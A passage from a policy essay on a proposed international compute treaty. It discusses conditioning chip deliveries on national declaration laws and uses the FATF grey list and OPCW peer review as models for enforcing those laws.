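A compute treaty would have a better way to get declaration laws passed, because states without one would need chips from other members. The treaty body, which would authorize chip sales under the MIRI draft, could refuse any delivery that would create a covered cluster in a state with no declaration law. Poor states with no clusters could then take as long as they liked, and Kenya would need its law only by the day its first large shipment was due. Microsoft would want the law as much as the treaty body did, so its lobbyists would press for it too. The rule wouldn't cover chips that had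 arrived before the treaty, so existing hubs would need a fixed deadline.

#### Peer review and public lists

The OPCW has for years published the status of each member's law by name, but this seems to cause governments little embarrassment. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, also publishes lists, and governments work hard to get off them. Assessors from other countries read a state's laws, visit for about two weeks, and grade both the laws and how well they work in practice. A state with serious gaps goes on the "grey list" with a plan to fix them. Banks in other countries then check customers from that state more carefully, which makes business slower and more expensive. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income.

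The United Arab Emirates was placed on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list in March 2022 and removed in February 2024, after it tightened supervision and raised fines. This is the best evidence that a rich hub with powerful business interests will improve its enforcement when its customers' costs depend on it. It is only one case, and getting a bank to tighten its controls is easier than challenging a company chaired by the national security adviser. But grey-listing does not rely on the host's goodwill. Grading how laws work in practice also avoids a weakness of the count of national chemical weapons laws, in which an unused law from 2010 scores the same as a working one.

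Peer review has been more lenient with large states. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying the owners of companies, but the country never went on the grey list. Congress passed a law to close the gap, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. If the United States and China controlled the Executive Council of a compute treaty, as they initially would under the MIRI draft, they would judge Malaysia's register while each could keep itself off any similar list, and hub states would notice. Malaysia would have a better reason to accept its grade if reviewers were drawn by lot from all the members and published every grade, including those of the United States and China.
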